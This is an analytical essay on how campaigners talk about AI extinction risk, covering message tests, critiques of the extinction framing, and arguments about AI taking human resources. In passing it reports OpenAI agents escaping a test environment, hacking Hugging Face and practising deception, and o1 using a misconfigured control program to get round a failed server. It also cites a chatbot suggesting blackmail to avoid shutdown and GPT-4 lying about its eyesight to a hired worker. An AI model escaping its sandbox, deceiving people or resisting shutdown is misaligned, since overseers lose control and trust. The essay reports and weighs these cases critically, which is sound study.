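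With only three messages per theme, the test covers very few of the ways someone could talk about extinction. People disliked one mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," so much that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Without it, they would have picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Three different sentences about extinction might likewise have done noticeably better or worse. The paper acknowledges that it tested few messages, but it also found that a message's theme mattered more than its style. It seems fair to conclude that extinction starts at a disadvantage, though not that every message about it would lose.

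Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, yet they did better than the messages about existential risk. If people were mainly avoiding reminders of death, both themes should have done badly. Lack of familiarity looks like the better explanation.

Which theme ranks highest also depends on which others are tested. When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 worries about AI, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, but none of them was a theme in the October test. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, run in March 2026 by the research group Social Change Lab. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about a harm, using an index that ran up to 100. Environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Extinction also came last in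 the American test, but that test didn't include environmental damage.

The jobs messages succeeded, but people in focus groups rarely connected their own job to politics, even though they cared deeply about jobs, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Campaigners may be safer with a message about children, because concern about children crosses party lines and all three messages on that theme did well.

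The organisations behind the message test also have an interest in its result, which suggests a need for well-aimed campaigns about everyday harms, the kind of work they do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes Seismic as "a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety". In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a press release for an earlier survey, founder Sander Volten said his team had mapped public opinion and found "five places where it's tinder-dry". This interest doesn't make the test wrong, and people who fear extinction have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail.

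Opponents will still use it against them. When Blue Rose Research (2026) polled Americans on AI and jobs, *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the poll "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". ITIF thought the poll used leading questions and was meant to test Democratic messaging.

### What people in five countries worry about

The choice of jobs and children came partly from a survey that Seismic ran in June 2025, with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but they expected it to make many of the things they cared about worse. Sixty percent were concerned that AI would replace human relationships, and 57 percent that it would affect jobs. About half of parents worried that their child might befriend an AI, and more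 than two-thirds that their child might fall in love with one.

Trippenbach and colleagues connect this to grievance. Respondents on lower incomes worried more about AI, and people on lower incomes also tend to trust institutions less. The researchers suggest that they see AI as one more part of a system that already works against them. On this view, a speaker who treats AI as a separate scientific question has missed why people are angry about it.

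The authors also used the survey to look for people who might act. They sorted respondents into twenty groups, based on where each person stood between pairs of opposing statements, and recommend starting with two of them:

- Tech-Positive Urbanites like technology, mostly have mid-level white-collar jobs, and are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
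- World Guardians are older, richer and more progressive. They feel fairly secure in their own jobs but worry about future generations. More than half are concerned about AI making decisions in war (57%) and in politics (54%).

World Guardians don't fit the theory of self-reference very well, because they worry most about harm to other people. Their fears about war and politics are also close to the fear of losing control. Blue Rose Research found that 79% of Americans were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer job openings, but only 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. (Oddly, only 52% were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason, so naming AI seems to have made the loss more worrying.) People evidently can care about harms that won't happen to them, though they may need to be able to picture the victims.

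Some of these results are already dated. Futurion (2026) found that Swedes had a more negative view of AI's effects than people in the five countries had a year earlier. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration.

### From a familiar harm to a general law

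A campaign about chatbots and children could succeed completely and do nothing to prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore need to explain how such campaigns could help prevent it, and their answer is legislation. They point out that air quality, biodiversity and energy security were once separate causes that eventually came together as "the environment". Worries about AI might combine in the same way, until politicians face demands from so many groups that they pass broad laws.

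Suicides linked to chatbots are their main example. A legislature that wanted to prevent more such deaths might require companies to test AI systems before release, let independent auditors inspect them, make developers liable for harm and protect employees who report problems. All of these measures would also help against a misaligned AI, even if the parents who demanded the law had never heard of misalignment.

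The paper lists several ways this could stall. Politicians might stop at age limits, parental controls or a symbolic ban, which would calm the public without giving any regulator new powers. The industry might dismiss the concerns as a moral panic. So the paper says that campaigners would have to push deliberately for broad reforms and present each scandal as evidence of a general failure to govern AI.

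*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent. After Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and the campaign that followed helped produce the Online Safety Act. The government has since extended the Act to AI chatbots, which shows that a law can expand beyond the case that prompted it. But this extension only added another online danger to children, and the Act is still far from covering an AI that escapes human control.

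The post also mentions that California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, in the same session as SB 53, which requires the biggest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. There is no sign that one law helped the other pass. SB 53 addresses catastrophe openly, so its passage is at least as good an argument for asking directly for safeguards against catastrophe. The post calls the overlap between those safeguards and everyday ones the least proven part of the case.

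An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is not checking whether it can break into other computers, so someone who has thought about loss of control has to help write the law. A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the AI agents broke in while OpenAI was evaluating them.

### Two guides to the same conversation

Many campaigners begin with familiar issues but intend to raise extinction before the conversation ends. Two organisations have published advice on how to do this.

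The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends opening with values that nearly everyone shares. Nobody wants a car that blows up or a medicine with unexpected side effects, and the wish for AI that works as intended is the same wish with more at stake. It tells speakers to avoid jargon, so "AI alignment" becomes "keeping AIs under human control" and "existential risk" becomes "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes". (Extinction is only part of existential risk, so that substitution is slightly inaccurate.)

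The Center also advises speakers to listen first, because the other person may already have similar worries. Someone who fears unemployment may really fear losing control of their life, which resembles human disempowerment on a small scale. Someone who complains about biased AI is worried about a system that has learned something its makers didn't intend. This is the most useful advice in either guide because it gives the speaker a reason to discuss the listener's concern for its own sake, and that concern is often connected to existential risk.

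*Talking to friends and the public*, by the British campaign group ControlAI, sets out a fixed order for the conversation, starting with what AI can do today, then moving to near-term problems and finally to longer-term risks. It also supplies analogies. One is that engineers had to design the safety systems of nuclear reactors before the reactors were switched on, because it is too late to add them to a running reactor. For sceptics, it recommends acknowledging the point and then "bridging" back to the core message, usually by quoting people who build AI, such as Sam Altman's remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us".

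The Center for AI Safety warns that nobody wants to hear a script, and suggests that speakers explain how they came to worry. ControlAI's version is easier to learn, but a friend may notice the bridging. ControlAI doesn't always start gently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it has worked with YouTube creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

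Both guides make the last part of the conversation sound easier than it is. The Center lists deepfake fraud among its present-day examples, then calls it "a small step" to the dangers of more capable systems. But in a deepfake fraud, the AI does what a criminal user wants, and a more capable AI would do it better. A listener needs a different argument to see why AI might act against everyone's wishes, including its user's.

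### When the example is the same kind of thing

In the summer of 2026, communicators got an example that did involve an AI acting against its makers' wishes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes what happened when a message-testing firm used it.

In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its first script, tested on 28 and 29 July, moved from current harms to the risk of catastrophe, which it supported with warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the script fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This is a problem for ControlAI's advice, which relies on similar quotations.

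Before the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in came out. Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and says that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering. Its recommended message now has four parts:

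1. Problems people have today, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children.
2. The Hugging Face incident.
3. Catastrophic harm, whether from people using AI or from AI acting by itself.
4. Specific laws, such as government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch".

This is weaker evidence than an experiment because Engagious gives no scores and changed other things between the rounds. For example, the second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising. AI users had rejected the old claim because they didn't think AI was making them dumber.

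Still, both scripts began with familiar harms, and in the first those harms were not enough to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. Talking about jobs may make people willing to listen, but it gives them no reason to believe that an AI could escape control, whereas describing an incident in which one briefly did gives them some reason. The tests also support Trippenbach and colleagues on a different point, because participants in the first round backed all six laws that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

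A real incident is easy to overstate. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Viewers could easily conclude that a chatbot had tried to kill someone. A speaker who cites the Hugging Face break-in should say both that it was real and that it happened during a test, because an audience that learns about the test later may start to doubt that the break-in was real.

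### Whether the speaker is hiding something

The obvious objection to this approach is that it hides the speaker's real worry. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone but knocks on doors to talk about chatbots and homework is at best leaving out the main thing. MIRI's argument for candour also applies here, because listeners asked to support parental controls will assume that parental controls are roughly what the problem requires.

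Trippenbach and colleagues have a partial defence. They published their strategy under their own names, and they don't ask anyone to pretend. Job losses and damage to children are serious even if AI never threatens humanity, and a person can sincerely care about both. Their advice on vivid stories is harder to defend. They observe that such stories make people think an event is more common than it may be, and then recommend them "regardless of how common they may be". The same weakness in human judgement makes detailed takeover stories so persuasive, so a campaigner who exploits it with stories about suicides has no good grounds to object when someone else does so with stories about killer robots.

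There is also a practical risk, because opponents already accuse the AI safety movement of running a covert campaign. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that groups worried about extinction do fund videos that don't always mention extinction. A parent who joined a campaign for safer chatbots might feel used after reading that its funders were mainly thinking about superintelligence.

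Speakers can avoid most of this by adding one sentence. They could say, "What worries me most is that we could lose control of AI altogether, but the companies that won't test their chatbots properly are the same ones building it." They would still be starting with a familiar harm. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, goes further. He tells strangers in bars and airports early on, "I think we might all die." By his account, they swear and ask him to explain. But he is good company and they have time to talk, so the same approach might not work as well in a campaign leaflet.

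## The case against the extinction framing

Critics of the extinction framing would object to a sentence about losing control of AI wherever a speaker put it. They think campaigns about AI would be more honest and help more people if they left extinction out.

Critics of the extinction framing argue that the danger is speculative, and that talk of it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting, helps the companies that build AI, and relies on a false picture of evolution. Some of these charges can be right even if others are wrong, because a warning can help companies or draw attention away from other subjects whether or not it is true.

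### The people AI already harms

In June 2023, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* ran an editorial telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made the same argument more angrily that August in *Scientific American*, in an article titled "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They list existing harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Hanna and Bender also include the harm to badly paid contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots learn to avoid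 it.

Hanna and Bender want governments to rely on peer-reviewed studies of such harms, and they dismiss much of the research behind the extinction warnings as "junk science". They complained, fairly, that OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data but wouldn't let outsiders see the data to check. But they also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls and denied that they could reason at all, which looks wrong now that language models have broken into Hugging Face. Their list of harms doesn't depend on this claim, though, since software can get the wrong man arrested without being able to reason.

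*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by three academics and a Google vice president (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues), argues that the two concerns compete because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. A rule designed for superintelligence may also get in the way of other aims. For example, limits on publishing AI models might help prevent a runaway system but could make it harder to inspect models or break up monopolies.

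They also claim that prioritising extinction may hurt work on known harms, while the reverse "is not true". This asymmetry is the weakest part of their argument. If attention is finite, time spent on biased hiring software also takes time away from work on loss of control. The asymmetry holds only if work on present harms also protects against extinction. Some of it might, such as research on detecting manipulation by AI, but banning face recognition in policing would not help stop an AI from copying itself out of a laboratory.

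Many critics hold more moderate positions than their headlines suggest. Richards and colleagues say that research on existential risk should continue, and object only to making it a global priority. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper from a European campaign group, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that the risks could be extreme but favors addressing more urgent harms first, because research funding is limited. A communicator could satisfy all three by mentioning extinction less often.

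### Is the danger too speculative to discuss?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that observable AI risks such as job loss demand action now, while existential ones "divert attention to science fiction". Other critics call existential risks "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's phrase for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people actually face.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make this charge most systematically. They searched two large databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk and read the 81 papers that met their criteria. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Others calculated probabilities and dates, which the reviewers think makes guesswork look more precise than it is. Almost none discussed the chips, power supplies, money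 or politics that any such AI would depend on.

The last finding is the most useful to communicators, because a listener who asks "where would it get the electricity?" deserves an answer. But a review of 81 papers can show only that the arguments in those papers are weak. The best-known versions of the argument don't rely on consciousness, and Bareis and colleagues' search left out books, blogs and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. They also misjudge the politics, crediting the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he has publicly ridiculed the idea.

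Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, disputes the argument itself in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She points out that someone you send for a cup of coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them. She thinks expecting this of an AI rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo adds that a system would care about surviving only if, like a living body, it had to keep maintaining itself or fall apart. Today's language models aren't like this, because nothing they write affects whether they continue to exist.

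Stuart Russell's usual reply is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. On this view, survival can be an instrumental goal even for a system with no body to maintain. Mitchell is right that people stop at one cup, but whether an AI would also stop depends on the goals that training produces. She also concedes that AI systems with access to things like bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". In conceding this, she gives up most of the practical point, because losing your savings does much the same harm whether or not the system truly wanted them.

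### "Big bang, low bar"

In the journal article *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He doesn't try to prove that AI is dangerous. Emergency rooms already accept many false alarms over chest pain because missing a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

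Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests starting from airline safety. About 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, and if three a year end in a serious accident, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He regards that as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI.

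Setting the risk aside therefore requires extreme confidence, while looking into it requires showing only that it isn't negligible. Price thinks *Nature* can't have had the expertise for such confidence, and that calling the concerns "fearmongering" when leading researchers held them was "little short of reckless".

Richards and colleagues anticipated this kind of argument and compared it to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. If a loss counts as infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, and reasoned debate stops. This is a good objection to infinite losses, but the loss of about eight billion people is finite. A 1-in-10,000 chance of it comes to 800,000 expected deaths, which is a large but finite number. Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI are "very far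 from tiny".

Their asteroid example has the same weakness. They observe that governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike, because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. The median AI researcher's estimate for AI over the same period is 5%, which is 50,000 times higher. A critic can reasonably think 5% is far too high, but calling the risk "speculative" doesn't show that it is.

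Under Price's rule, institutions should keep a possible disaster under review. Its supporters may overlook that the rule doesn't specify how much to spend on that disaster, much less require every leaflet to open with it. A government could pay for good research on loss of control while its ministers talked mostly about fraud. Price wants one community to work on both kinds of risk, as do Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

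### A false picture of evolution

Warnings about AI often compare it to a new species that will dominate people because it is cleverer, as people came to dominate gorillas. At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that four billion years of evolution show that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", according to Quanta Magazine. But most living things, such as grass, survive without doing either.

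Richards and colleagues make the full case against this picture. Species depend on one another in a web, and natural selection very often produces cooperation between them. Biologists don't rank species by intelligence, and intelligence doesn't determine which ones die out. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

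They argue that when one species does wipe out another, it competes for the same resources, hunts the other or changes the environment. They think AI does none of these things at present, and that it depends on people for chips and electricity much as people depend on plants for oxygen. So they expect the relationship to be mutually beneficial.

This is a good reason to drop the claim that "the smarter species always wins", which is false. It is a weaker objection to the underlying argument, which starts from goals and resources and would apply to a machine with no evolutionary history. The Devonian example even supports that argument. The plants killed other creatures without hostility, simply by growing, which is close to what the food-and-energy explanation predicts for AI. A speaker could replace the gorilla example with the plants and lose very little.

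Richards and colleagues also accept that if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, a superintelligence might decide that people were "a drain on resources". But they expect full automation to be far off, and they think people will have many chances to step in before then. So they disagree with those who warn of extinction mostly about how soon this could happen and whether anyone would notice in time.

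### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

*Nature* also argued that the image of an all-powerful AI benefits technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares the companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, whose executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by pointing to an enormous future danger that makes present harms look small and that only they seem able to control.

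Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events at the European Commission. In 2021 the Commission's documents on AI risk didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction, and a few seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

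One event following another is weak evidence of a strategy, and Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on one. He leaves out that the Act adopted in 2024 placed special duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such duties.

Companies can also gain from frightening stories about their products, which an essay in Quanta Magazine suggests are "the best advertising money can't buy". In 2024 Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a captcha (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), had hired a human online to solve it and claimed to have poor eyesight. Quanta checked the test records and found that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and prompted it when it lost track. The model did make up the excuse about its eyesight, but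 OpenAI's published account left out the researchers' help.

Regulation could serve the companies too. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) warns that licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures may favour the largest laboratories, because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The paper says much depends on how the rules are designed. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the biggest developers, so it seems unlikely to protect them from smaller ones.

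Two facts fit poorly with the charge that extinction talk is mainly a way for AI companies to avoid regulation. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro were all writing about dangerous AI years before OpenAI existed. And in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI that people worried about catastrophe had helped to draft.

More recently, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI wrote to congressional offices in September 2026, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Critics can see this appeal as an attempt to shape the law and supporters can see it as sincere, so it isn't much help in deciding between them.

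A related charge is hypocrisy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement thought their systems might soon kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. An executive could answer that a rival would carry on, but that answer is very convenient for the executive. The charge doesn't apply to groups such as MIRI and PauseAI, which do call for a halt.

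This affects whom to quote, but not whether AI is dangerous. A listener has good reason to discount a chief executive's warning about his own product, and conservatives in the Engagious tests were unmoved by a script that relied on such warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, is a better person to quote.

### Testing the distraction claim

The belief that dramatic stories about AI distract people is older than the 2023 debate. Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), and many of them held this belief. But the interviews didn't test whether such stories actually distract people.

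Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened.

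The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The corrected P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. A low value means a difference this large would rarely arise by chance, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off.

| What participants judged | Experiment and scale | Difference | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
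| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are also positive, although only one of those six is clearly different from zero. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, most of the estimates should be negative.

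The exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This result narrowly missed the cut-off for statistical significance. It is plausible, because a biased hiring program may well seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the third, larger experiment didn't replicate it. Based on the published figures, that experiment's results are compatible with effects from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the earlier one. Only the second experiment had British participants, so a national difference remains possible.

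Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the idea that a few articles about extinction make people stop caring about bias or job loss. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said publicly in response to the paper that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

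However, participants saw five headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from seeing years of news coverage. The table also shows ratings, which don't make anyone choose between harms, whereas the critics' argument is about limited resources such as newspaper space, research grants and legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider research, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether it happens in institutions.

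### Newspapers, legislators and money

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles that described a negative effect of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as job loss and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. An article could fall into several categories.

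So extinction did not dominate the news, even in the period that included the 2023 statement. But environmental damage appeared in 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk, which gives some support to critics who say that AI's use of energy and water went unnoticed. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and they used a language model to sort them. Their counts also treat a front-page story the same as a short item on page twelve, and totals for the whole period can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose.

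The American Congress seems to discuss both subjects together. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and one on election deepfakes, in a series that had opened with general rules for AI. Leach mainly objects that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. This supports Hanna and Bender's worry about who gets to define the problem, but the objection would apply just as much if the witnesses had never mentioned extinction.

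Later examples look similar. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House discussion in April 2026 at which members raised leaks of government data, AI-generated pornography and fears of "destruction". Reason magazine reports that Senator Josh Hawley sponsors a bill to assess the most advanced models for catastrophic risks. He also sponsors the GUARD Act, which would keep companion chatbots away from children. When AI researchers issued new warnings about the future of humanity, Common Dreams quoted an official of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who complained that Congress still hadn't acted.

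These examples suggest that concern about one danger can draw attention to the other, but a different selection of examples might suggest the opposite. Both subjects also compete with others for attention. The race with China was the dominant AI topic in Congress in mid-2025, according to R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

A trade-off seems most likely in funding, because a funder can spend a grant only once. Even there, the critics would need to show where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who funds research on extinction might otherwise have funded audits of hiring software, or malaria research.

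## Would an advanced AI take the resources people live on?

The food-and-energy explanation could be wrong about what an AI would do, because an AI might find its energy elsewhere or have a reason to leave people theirs.

The explanation is a fair simplification of what would happen if an AI did not care about people at all and nobody could stop it. It is much less reliable as a forecast, because some researchers who fear an AI takeover also think an AI might spare people if it cared about them even slightly.

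### The Sun is much bigger than Earth

Nearly all the energy in the solar system comes from the Sun, but an AI might still take our fields. Soares's explanation, that an indifferent AI could take both, is correct but doesn't show how little the AI would lose by leaving Earth alone. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) quantifies that loss. It responds to accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible, some of whom argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

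If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy it collected by about 4.5 ten-billionths. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. You can't count on Arnault to give you $77 just because he could easily spare it, and you can't count on an AI to leave the gap for that reason either.

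Arnault might well give somebody $77, but Yudkowsky's narrower claim is that being able to spare the money doesn't make him want to give it. Similarly, the size of the Sun affects what share of the available energy an AI would give up by sparing us, but not whether it would spare us. An AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, and growing enough wheat to supply that energy takes less than 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

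The objection is stronger if the AI would be satisfied long before it needed the whole Sun. Yudkowsky answers briefly that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another AI. He argues at more length that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to persist. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a piece of text, but the server failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control program left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the text.

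This is good evidence of persistence, and OpenAI's agents went much further when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. But o1's task was over once it had the text. An AI can pursue a task relentlessly and still have a use for only a limited amount of energy. Yudkowsky expects training to leave an AI with many goals, including at least one that it could always serve a little better with more energy. One such goal would be enough to give it a reason to keep acquiring more. That is plausible, but it's a guess about systems nobody has built yet.

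An AI would need mines, factories and rockets on Earth before it could collect much sunlight in space, and building them at full speed could ruin the climate. Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, commented under *But why would the AI kill us?* that this risk is more important and easier to believe than the AI enclosing the Sun. A speaker who meets this objection should probably begin with what happens before the AI leaves Earth.

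### People don't fight ants for crumbs

In September 2024, Palisade Research, the nonprofit that Jeffrey Ladish runs, offered at least $20 for the best evidence for each of 21 of its beliefs and the same for the best evidence against it. The offer appeared on the forum LessWrong in *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* (benwr and Ladish, 2024). One belief was that people's need for at least some resources would put them in "life-or-death conflict" with powerful misaligned AI in the long run. According to the supporting document, any sufficiently advanced set of agents "will monopolize all energy sources" and leave none for anyone else.

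The commenter Milan W replied that even a superintelligence has to consider opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. A person could take the crumbs from an ants' nest, but would get more food by putting the same effort into almost anything else. Likewise, an AI might find it easier to mine asteroids and collect sunlight in orbit than to fight people for their power stations.

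An advanced AI might eventually get its energy from space, but at first the easiest energy to get is probably on Earth, where people have already built power stations, grids and mines. Factories and refineries take years to build, so an AI in a hurry would have good reason to want the existing ones. The comparison with ants is also misleading, because ants need almost nothing that people need, while people and computers both use electricity. Milan W claimed only that an AI might sidestep human energy sources "at least for a while". If the AI's industry kept growing, it would run out of easier options.

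Milan W's other argument is better. A misaligned AI could still have some concern for people. Most people in rich countries would like chimpanzees to survive in the wild but don't want to give them very much. An AI with a similar attitude might take the rest of the universe and leave Earth to us, in which case humanity would lose "spectacularly" but wouldn't have to fight to survive.

Chimpanzees are a slightly worrying example, since they are endangered and their numbers in the wild are falling. People who wish them well still cut down their forests. Even if the AI kept its word, people would survive only as long as it wanted them to. That would still be an existential catastrophe, but a speaker who says that an AI would take our food is predicting extinction, which is considerably worse.

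### Trade and the price of bread

Economists have a more hopeful reason to expect peace. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but argues that people could still have well-paid work. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

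Smith imagines an AI that can earn $1,000 an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, and a human doctor who produces $200 an hour. Suppose that the human would be worth only $50 an hour as an engineer:

| Who does what for an hour | Value of the medicine | Value of the engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as doctor, human as engineer | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| Human as doctor, AI as engineer | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

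The AI is five times better at medicine, but every hour it spends with patients means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering, so it makes sense to pay the human to see them. Smith adds that cheaper and more plentiful AI wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable things for the AI to do. The argument holds as long as there is never enough AI to do everything.

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not whether the wage will buy food. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* says that "Comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat".

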